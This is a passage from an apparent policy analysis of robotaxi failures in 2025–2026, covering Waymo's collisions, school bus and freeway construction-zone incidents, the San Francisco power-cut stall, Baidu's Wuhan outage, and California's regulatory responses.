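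Waymo (2022) described the reference driver in its model as never tired or distracted and always watching the hazard, and acknowledged that no human performs at that level. Waymo probably used this model for the Santa Monica crash, and if so, an average driver would have hit the child at more than 14 mph.

But the comparison covers only what happens after an emergency has begun. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman said that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release the video so that others could see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

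Waymo's own numbers support Koopman. A car's stopping distance rises with the square of its speed, so a car that can brake from 17 mph to under 6 mph can brake from 15 mph to a complete stop in the same distance. A Waymo travelling 2 mph slower would therefore probably have stopped before reaching her, assuming that it detected her at the same distance and braked equally hard. A human driving at 10 mph would probably have stopped in time too, even with slower reactions.

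The car was going slower than the 25 mph limit at that spot, and slower than many drivers would have been, but 17 mph may still have been too fast. The car was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance it would cover in less than two seconds, and parents were dropping off children all around it. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation on January 28, NHTSA said it would examine whether the car had used appropriate caution and how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools during drop-off. It is also looking at whether the cars obey posted speed limits.

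Both that investigation and the NTSB's appear to still be open. The NTSB has published only preliminary facts and has not said how fast the car was going in the 15 mph zone.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a reference model, developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, that it calls a "careful, competent human driver benchmark for collision avoidance". The name resembles Koopman's standard, but he would also judge how a driver approaches a crowded street before there is any collision to avoid.

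### Which failure did Waymo contain?

Waymo's car limited the harm in the Santa Monica crash by braking on its own. Unlike Cruise's car in 2023, it then stayed where it was until a remote agent directed it to the kerb. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day. We don't yet know whether the fleet needs correcting, but if it does, Waymo could make every car drive more slowly near schools at drop-off time.

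The school bus violations look worse, even though they caused no collision. The cars had no fallback because the software did not identify passing the bus as a mistake. Waymo told NHTSA that a car passing a bus could still detect a child and avoid a collision. That protection is real, but in Santa Monica a car with the same generation of the system detected a child immediately and still hit her.

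A person could sometimes have stepped in before a car passed a bus, but the person who did so on January 12 gave the wrong answer. Waymo could have kept its whole fleet away from school buses from November onwards and decided not to. The violations continued for at least four months after it tried to correct the software. Austin's tickets gave Waymo little reason to hurry. Bot Mutiny reports that they were $300 each, so all 24 would have cost $7,200.

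This failure kept recurring, so it was not contained. Waymo lost control of how its cars behaved around school buses and kept them in service anyway. It never lost control of the fleet, because it could always have parked the cars during school hours. Whether the failure counts as a loss of control therefore depends on which of these the company needed to control.

An update can reach every car at once, but it removes only the causes that engineers have found. An illegal pass could result from the rule about priority vehicles, a remote agent's mistake, or perhaps misread lights, and the bus's camera would record much the same thing in each case. Waymo can test a fix in a parking lot, as it did in December, but the fix has worked only if the violations stop. Austin could check this because all its buses had cameras. Koopman thinks other school districts should consider installing them before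 robotaxis arrive.

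## Waymo's removal from California freeways

In November 2026, California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. According to Waymo, the cars had hit nothing and nobody had been hurt. The company had already withdrawn the cars once that year to fix the problem, recalled 3,871 of them and returned them to freeways.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

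Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A year later it had extended them to five of its operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The first incident occurred in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, when a Waymo drove past ramp-closure signs and entered a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the cars were better at learning about closures and responding to them. Waymo later gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). News reports usually leave out the April restriction, and Waymo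 did not specify which cities it covered.

Four weeks later, on May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide.

Waymo's safety board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered every Waymo that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) put the number of incidents at "more than a dozen". There were at least thirteen, since Waymo's filing also mentions unspecified "other events". In a statement to the press, Waymo called the problem "an area of improvement" (Quartz, 2026).

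Waymo installed new software between June 16 and June 29. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report the return until July 29. The company may have driven without paying passengers during the month in between.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, which is unsurprising for cars that share software. Waymo's filing doesn't give the times between entries, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had a chance to send the later cars a warning.

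### What the software got wrong

Waymo said its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It said these faults could occur separately or together.

The Phoenix entries fit the first description. Those closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them and routed its cars around them. The cars were not rerouted, and they then drove past the closure signs. A detailed map made in advance doesn't help in this situation, because it shows a closed lane as an ordinary one. Gadget Review's *Waymo Recalls 4,000 Robotaxis Due To Risk of Entering Construction Zones* also concluded that the cars struggle when the road no longer matches the map.

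The Bay Area entries are stranger because the cars drove through a line of cones. Waymo did not identify the "other hazards" they were avoiding, but one may have been a car that slowed suddenly or merged from the side. To avoid it, the Waymo car would need empty space, and the emptiest space on the freeway may be the lane that a construction crew has just closed. Cones stand far enough apart for a car to fit between them. The software could steer through a gap if it treats each cone as a small object to avoid and gives too little weight to the whole line as a sign that the lane is closed. This explanation is a guess, but it fits what Waymo told NHTSA.

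It is also harder for a robotaxi to be cautious on a freeway. A car that is unsure what it is seeing can slow down or stop on a city street and ask a remote agent, but if it stops in a live freeway lane, it may be hit from behind at 65 mph. Designers therefore have good reason to program the car to keep moving and give priority to other traffic. That priority becomes dangerous when the only lane clear of traffic is one where people are working.

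The June update changed several things:

- The software got better at recognising freeway construction zones.
- It gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards.
- It slowed the car down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone.
- It responded better to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in one.

Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

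Slowing down is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it protects workers even when the car wrongly enters a work zone. Remote help is of little use until the car has slowed. At 60 mph, a car travels 880 feet in the ten seconds an agent might take to study the images and reply.

### Waymo's recalls

Gadget Review counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth.

| Filed | What the cars did |
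|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hit a pickup truck that was being towed |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones |

The last three problems involved conflicts between sensible rules. In the school bus case, a car that had correctly stopped could drive on because its software determined that it was in the way. In the flooding case, the car slowed "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane" and then kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). At least some of the construction-zone entries also happened because the software ranked one danger above another. Better sensors would not fix these faults. Engineers have to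 find each situation in which two rules conflict and decide which takes priority, and so far they have often found these situations by watching the cars make mistakes.

NHTSA noted that by April 20 Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy for the flooding problem. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in May while engineers worked on the software. In both cases it narrowed the cars' operational design domain, as Koopman had wanted it to do around school buses. It did not do so there, which makes it harder to credit the company with a consistent policy.

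### The incidents of November 2026

On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it, usually so that a crew can clear the road ahead. In a widely shared video, an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

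The June update could not be expected to prevent the second incident, because its improved response to emergency vehicles applied only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The car in the second incident was on an open freeway.

The Highway 101 entries are more troubling because Waymo had told NHTSA that every driverless car had the new software. Neither Waymo nor the state has publicly explained the entries. The old fault may have persisted in some situations, or a later release may have introduced a new one. Illegal passes of school buses also continued after Waymo's first repair, and at least one had a different cause.

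Waymo restricted freeway driving in May the day after seven of its cars entered a closure, but in November at least one of its cars was still on a Bay Area freeway the day after three entered one.

On November 11, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and public service. The public found out six days later, when the DMV announced the restriction by email, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

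Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". California has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but the cars there run the same driving system. Although six of the spring entries had happened in Arizona, Waymo itself took the cars off Phoenix's freeways.

### What "imminent hazard" means

DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told the public radio station KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where people and equipment are at work. The traffic break also contributed to the decision.

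The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines an "imminent hazard" as an operating condition that presents "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury" may occur or get worse unless the state restricts or stops operations before it can finish investigating the risk. This was the last draft that the department put out for comment before adopting its new rules.

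The DMV therefore had to believe that the public could not safely wait for an investigation to end, but not that a crash was imminent. It also did not need to cite an injury, because the definition concerns a condition and the harm it is likely to cause. That harm must be severe, so minor damage such as scraped mirrors would not qualify.

However, the definition contains no numbers, and nobody has defined "substantial likelihood". The new rules also have a lower standard, "unreasonable risk", which the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted is also undefined. The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts or suspends a permit because a fleet poses an unreasonable risk, but it can act the same day if the fleet poses an imminent hazard.

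The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the company five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. If Waymo received its order on November 11, its deadline to request a hearing was November 16, the day before the public learned of the order. Waymo's public statements were about working with the DMV, not contesting its decision.

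By November, Waymos were known to have entered construction zones at least 16 times without hitting anyone. This record offers limited reassurance, because even if one entry in ten led to a collision, there would be a nearly one in five chance of 16 harmless entries in a row. A collision with a person on foot at freeway speed would very probably be severe.

The evidence is weaker on how often the cars were still entering closures. The DMV publicly identified only three entries since the summer update, all on November 5, about 14 weeks after passengers returned. Another entry during a long investigation was likely, but a severe injury was much less certain. The DMV's finding is defensible, though it relied more on judgment than on calculation.

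Precursors alone were therefore enough to trigger intervention. In 2023, by contrast, the CPUC had dismissed San Francisco's reports of blocked fire engines as "anecdotes", and the DMV first cut Cruise's fleet after a collision that injured a passenger. Waymo's freeway incidents would not have appeared in the federal crash data, because companies do not have to report events without a physical impact.

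The DMV seems to have acted because the repair had failed, rather than because of the number of entries. Thirteen entries in the spring led to a withdrawal that Waymo described as voluntary, while three in November led to an order. Groveman emphasised that the new incidents had come after earlier "restrictions and corrective actions". A failed repair is a sensible threshold because a first incident shows that the software has a fault, while a repeat after the repair also shows that the company's own checks did not detect that the fault was still there.

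### The powers California lacked in 2023

The rule in force when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian was *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the California Code of Regulations. It let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit but included no milder option. The department could suspend a permit immediately if it judged that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation". In August 2023, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the department's request.

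That arrangement works only while the company cooperates. It also leaves a regulator with poor options when a fleet is dangerous in one setting but acceptable elsewhere. Suspending Waymo's whole permit in November 2026 would have ended about 50,000 rides a day in California, nearly all of them probably unrelated to freeway construction. A regulator with only that option might well have waited to act until someone was hurt.

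The DMV proposed to fill the gap in its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025), which describes "incremental enforcement measures" for cases that do not call for a full suspension. Under the rules it adopted in April 2026, the department can:

- cut the number of cars a company runs each day, in all or part of its territory
- restrict the places, types of road, speeds or weather in which they drive
- shorten their hours
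- require a test driver or other staff on board

It can impose any of these immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The freeway order is a restriction by type of road.

The clause on immediate restrictions is worded a little carelessly, since it refers to a company's "testing" even though it is in the rules for public service. A lawyer might argue that the clause therefore doesn't cover public service, but another clause lets the DMV restrict a deployment permit immediately for the same reason.

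The new standard for immediate action is stricter in one respect, because it requires an imminent hazard with a substantial likelihood of severe injury, while the old phrase, "not safe for the public's operation," could mean almost anything. The DMV now has somewhat less discretion over when to act but much more over what action to take. This seems better, since a regulator will probably use a limited power sooner than a drastic one.

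Since July 1, 2026, the rules have also allowed police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the automated system was on. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's behaviour was dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data.

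These notices are meant to inform the regulator more than to punish the company. They could be useful on freeways, where the Highway Patrol is often present at closures. An officer who has had to swerve in front of a robotaxi would have good reason to request a priority review.

When it announced the rules, the California DMV said that local emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area during an emergency, and that a company whose cars do not comply may face restrictions or a suspension. A planned roadworks closure would not normally qualify as an emergency.

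### Was the order too strict, or too late?

Waymo did not dispute that the cars had entered the closure. KTVU reported that the company referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", and Potter reported that a spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A case against the order can start from there. As in the school bus dispute, some passengers will switch to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Others will stay with Waymo but travel on city streets, which, unlike freeways, have pedestrians and junctions. The order also covers every freeway at every hour, even where nobody is working. The DMV could have banned trips only at night, when crews do much of their work, or required a trained person in the driver's seat.

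These points have some weight, but narrower bans would have left gaps. A ban limited to planned closures would rely on Waymo knowing where they are and keeping its cars away, which the company had tried to arrange in April and again in June. A night-time ban would have missed some hazards, since a traffic break can happen at any time. A safety driver would have been a real safeguard, and Waymo has continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo's overall crash record is of limited help because it covers all kinds of driving and provides little evidence of what a car does after passing between two cones at 60 mph.

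The burden of the order is also modest, because Waymo's cars still serve city streets, where Sataua reports that the company provides more than half a million rides a week nationally.

The argument that California acted too late is more persuasive. By May 18 the state had reason to know that Waymos were driving into work zones. Even its old rules let the DMV immediately suspend any vehicle under an open federal recall of its automated driving system, which from June 17 included all 3,871 Waymos.

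Waymo had already removed its cars from the freeways in May, so there was little need to order them off, but it mattered who would decide that they could return. Groveman's mention of earlier restrictions suggests that the DMV was involved in some way, but Waymo described its withdrawal as voluntary. A company that withdraws voluntarily can return when it is satisfied with its own repair. Under a formal restriction, Waymo would have had to give the DMV data showing what it had fixed and satisfy the department before it lifted the restriction. That review might not have exposed the remaining problem, but someone outside the company would have had to look for it.

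The DMV was also slow to tell people. Six days passed between the Highway 101 entries and the order, and six more before the announcement. The first delay was shorter than in the Cruise case, in which the department waited 11 days after receiving the full video. The second is hard to justify, because the department had concluded that the cars endangered construction workers, who had an obvious interest in knowing.

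### What Waymo must show to return

On November 20, Anderson (2026) reported in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* that the national pause was still in place. As of early December, neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced an end date.

To get the California restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. This requirement is broader than the June recall, which covered emergency vehicles only in and around construction. Regulations require the company to submit data on how it has corrected the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

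A description of the new software should not be enough, because Waymo supplied one in July and three cars still entered a closure in November. The most useful evidence would be how many freeway closures and traffic breaks the cars have met since the latest change, and how many they handled without help. Waymo can collect this on its test drives if it records every time the specialist at the wheel had to take over. Staged closures on a test track would add cases quickly, though they are probably tidier than real ones.

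Any such evidence will also go out of date as the software changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this problem with Sataua about Waymo's crash record. A software release led to the school bus fault, and a future one could make the cars worse at handling cones. The DMV could require Waymo to repeat the closure tests before each major release reaches the freeway fleet. Its regulations set no pass mark, so the department will have to decide how many closures are enough.

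## When many robotaxis stop at once

A robotaxi that cannot work out what to do should stop, which is usually the safest choice on a quiet street. But when hundreds stop at the same time, they can delay buses and ambulances even if none of them hits anything.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or outside event disables many vehicles at once. Suppose each of a city's 800 robotaxis is stalled 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. At any moment about one car is stalled, and the chance of 50 being stalled at the same time is practically zero. Now suppose that all the cars also depend on something that fails once a year, such as a mobile network, a software release or remote support staff. The city will then have a mass stall about once a year, however reliable each car is on its own.

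### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits at the intersection until somebody answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

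Waymo (2026) later told the CPUC that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company said they had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. It did not explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. The sun had just set, so darkness and evening traffic may have lowered the driving software's confidence, but this is a guess.

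The city's records suggest that the trouble started earlier. SFMTA included them in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The timeline below combines both filings with the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit reported in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

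| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 | Requests to remote assistance surge |
| 5:28 | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
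| 5:32 | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area of a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is completely blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a car keeping a fire truck from the fire |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports of robotaxi incidents to the city peak |

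The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. One bus or tram lost 41 minutes behind a stalled Waymo.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 p.m., or nearly two per car. The figure counts stops, although SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, which SFCTA put at 63 or more, somebody had to retrieve the car.

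Waymo said that some of the long stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark light, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. The cars usually got through dark lights without a long stop, but they got stuck often enough to block streets all over the city.

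Nobody outside Waymo and the CPUC knows how long the typical blockage lasted. Waymo keeps the details confidential, and its representatives declined to share them with the city's supervisors at a hearing in March. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and a quarter of the reports involved more than one car. These are surely undercounts, because city workers had more urgent work than reporting robotaxis.

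### How the queue grew

Waymo has not published how many requests its staff received or how long the cars waited. A simple example shows how quickly a queue of requests can grow.

Suppose a fleet has 800 robotaxis and 20 remote agents, which is close to Waymo's worldwide ratio in early 2026. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, the agents can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day each car needs help once every 40 minutes, so the fleet makes 20 requests a minute and hardly any car has to wait.

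Then the power fails, and each moving car needs help every 10 minutes. Requests now arrive at 80 a minute, twice as fast as the agents can answer them.

| Minutes after the surge begins | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 160 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | about 250 | 6 minutes |
| 30 | about 380 | 9½ minutes |
| Eventually | 400 | 10 minutes |

The queue stops growing only because a waiting car sends no further requests. If Q cars are waiting, the others send (800 − Q) / 10 requests a minute, which falls to the agents' limit of 40 when Q reaches 400. The system is then stable again, but half the fleet is stopped in the road.

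If the questions also become harder and take a minute each, the agents can answer only 20 a minute. The queue then levels off at 600 cars, each waiting half an hour. Doubling both the fleet and the number of agents would leave the waiting times unchanged, but twice as many cars would be blocking the same streets.

The example leaves out Waymo's ability to move agents from quiet cities to a busy one, which shortens the queue. It also leaves out that the cars get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone has to free particular cars first, and an agent who sees one car's request at a time may not know which.

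Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut, which had disabled traffic lights, also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blamed the backlog for its delays and did not mention lost connections, but a car without a mobile connection could not have sent its question.

### The hotline failed at the same time

Waymo has a separate telephone line for police, firefighters and dispatchers. On the evening of the power cut, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's representatives later said the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed answers on this line.

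The hotline should have been the backup, since officials need it most when the cars are stuck, but it was slow for the same reason the cars were.

Six months earlier, Waymo had received a warning that nobody seems to have treated as a precursor. On June 8, 2025, during another emergency in San Francisco, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on it without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

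### What Waymo changed

In January, Waymo told the CPUC that its staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that the cars there can attribute dark lights to the outage and send fewer requests.

Reducing how often cars need help is a good way to shorten the queue. In the example above, the agents could just keep up if each car needed help every 20 minutes instead of every 10. Otherwise, Waymo would have to double the number of agents, and the extra agents would have little to do on most days.

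The change also removes a safeguard, because more cars will now enter dark intersections without confirmation from a remote agent. The loss may be small, since remote agents make mistakes too, as one did with the school bus in Austin, and a car blocking an intersection is itself a hazard. But Waymo hasn't published how often agents used to tell a car not to go.

Waymo also said it had trained its hotline staff better and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first. At the March hearing, covered in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, its representative could not say how many extra people the company had hired for surges.

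### Fireworks, floods and a prank

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in the gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). The common cause this time was a crowd, so a better understanding of dark traffic lights could not have helped. Better software also can't move a car with a flat battery, which needs a tow truck.

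Customers can also cause a jam. In August 2026, a prank sent about 50 Waymos to one street. The cars may all have been working perfectly. Waymo dispatches every car, so it could guard against this by limiting how many may head for the same block.

Flooding has caused trouble both when robotaxis kept driving and when they stopped. The May 2026 recall concerned cars that slowed for deep water on faster roads and then drove on. A car that stops at the water's edge avoids that danger but may block the street.

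During a storm on November 18, 2026, several Waymos caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It is unclear whether these cars stopped before entering the water or after driving into it.

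Waymo handled the storm better than the power cut. It followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service around 11 a.m. Five days later, with another storm and unusually high tides on the way, it stopped Bay Area rides at 4 a.m., before the worst of the weather, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so few passengers probably had reason to complain.

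Parking the cars before a storm is the most reliable way to prevent a mass stall, because the company doesn't have to rescue cars that are already in a depot. But this works only for events that somebody can forecast, so it wouldn't help in an earthquake, when the whole fleet would still be on the road.

### Baidu's cars in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in the largest mass stall known in China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and responded with transport officials and Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The stall seems to have started inside Baidu's own systems. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped.

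Some of the cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online. Others were stuck for hours. The police reported no injuries, though Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stalled cars from behind.

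In San Francisco, a waiting car was at least stopped at an intersection where drivers expected to stop. A robotaxi stopped in a fast lane is in danger, along with anyone inside it, so the name "minimal risk condition" was misleading if it described what these cars did.

Chinese authorities may have responded much more severely than California did. In *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, an article for investors, Miller (2026) blames the stoppage on a failure in Baidu's cloud computing system and reports that China stopped issuing new autonomous driving permits nationwide on April 29. Caixin and Reuters confirm neither claim, because they published their stories in the first two days, before officials had established a cause. If Miller is right, a failure at Baidu also stopped its competitors from expanding.

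### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California's rules for robotaxis in emergencies took effect on July 1, 2026, and the DMV's April regulations put them into practice. They look like a response to the power cut, but the legislature passed the underlying law in 2024, after San Francisco's complaints about blocked fire crews. FindLaw reproduces the statute, which has three main requirements for cars that drive with nobody on board:

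- The company must run an emergency telephone line and answer calls from officials within 30 seconds.
- Each car must have a two-way voice link that connects an official standing nearby to a remote operator within 30 seconds.
- When officials send the company an order to keep out of an area, it must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

The person who answers must know what the cars are doing and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

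Waymo would have broken the 30-second rule badly in December, but complying with it should be cheap. Dispatchers called 31 times in about five hours, or once every ten minutes. Two or three people could have answered nearly all those calls promptly if they had no other duties, above all answering the cars.

It is harder to know whether a company complies. In *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), SFMTA's letter to the DMV about a draft of the regulations, the city objected that the department would rely on companies to certify their own compliance. It wanted monthly figures on how many calls companies had answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. It also wanted a deadline for sending someone to a stuck car, because its crews had waited as long as 90 minutes. The statute does not require the monthly figures or set a deadline.

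The California DMV announced that robotaxis must leave a closed area, but the two-minute deadline applies only to sending the instruction, not to clearing the street. The DMV's original draft was broader, but the agency cut it back to the duty in the statute after commenters complained that it went too far.

A moving car can follow such an order by changing its route. A stalled fleet mostly could not:

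- A car waiting for an answer from remote assistance will stay where it is until the answer comes, unless the order takes priority over the question.
- A car behind another stalled robotaxi has nowhere to go.
- A car with a flat battery or no mobile signal cannot obey at all.

SFMTA told the DMV about robotaxis that drove too close to an emergency and then could not leave because firefighters and their equipment were too close to the cars.

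A company could therefore meet the deadline by sending its order on time, even if no car in the area moved. Any penalty from the DMV would come only after the emergency.

The order can still prevent a jam from getting worse by keeping other cars away. In December, San Francisco sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. asking companies to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo still blocked a fire crew heading there. City officials later asked for such messages to go directly into Waymo's software, but the company's representative would not commit to this at the March hearing. A large company probably could not rely on anything slower to meet the two-minute legal deadline.

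The rules were three days old when the cars stalled on July 4. KQED reported that Lurie then asked the state for more standards, including a requirement to prove that robotaxis are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic. A state bill would also improve coordination between the companies and emergency crews.

### Most of the stops would not count

Companies must now report to California's DMV how long each immobilised car stood in the road, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were immobilised together. Before the April regulations, the department learned of such cases from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

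Under the definition, though, a stop in traffic counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either in person or remotely. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 long stops in December would not count, because the car eventually drove on. A robotaxi could block a fire engine for 20 minutes while it waited for an agent to answer, and the company might not have to report it. SFMTA had warned the DMV about this gap in its letter two days before the power cut.

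The CPUC collects reports of every stop of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help. But the companies claim confidentiality for those reports, and Waymo released its December total voluntarily. San Francisco wants the number, length and location of the stops, which it could use to identify where a stalled fleet would do the most harm. Waymo's competitors could also learn from this information, but the stops happen on public streets, where anyone can see them.

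### Did Waymo lose control of its fleet?

Each car's fallback worked in the narrow sense that waiting kept the car from driving into a dangerous intersection. But the fallback also caused the harm, because the waiting cars blocked the street.

Remote agents could help any one car, but not all the cars that needed them at once. Firefighters and police moved some cars themselves, and SFMTA counted at least four such incidents. Waymo and the city agree that emergency crews should not have to do this so often.

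The third part of the test is whether the operator could stop or correct the whole fleet. Waymo suspended the service, but the cars were already standing still, and the city needed them to move. Reports peaked in the two hours after the suspension, perhaps because cars returning to the depots still had to cross dark intersections.

Waymo had only partial control of its cars in San Francisco during those hours. It could stop taking passengers, and most cars eventually got moving again, but it could not clear a particular street when a fire crew needed it. This was a temporary loss of control by the definition used for the other cases, and the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late shows why even a temporary loss can matter. Waymo resumed service in most of the city the next day.

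Waymo has some good arguments. The failed traffic lights would have caused jams even without robotaxis, and the city had told residents to stay home. Most 911 calls that day had nothing to do with the cars. SFMTA admits that it cannot separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the power cut. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking.

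That last claim goes too far, because marking a region as blacked out would solve only part of the problem in an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload the mobile network at once, just when fire crews most need clear streets. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

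San Francisco has asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and to have companies test the plans in exercises with local agencies. An exercise could include failures that Waymo's new tools don't address, for example by cutting off the remote staff and then asking the company to clear one street. The city says companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit, which is a good reason to hold the exercise before the fleet grows.

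## What a company must show before it starts service

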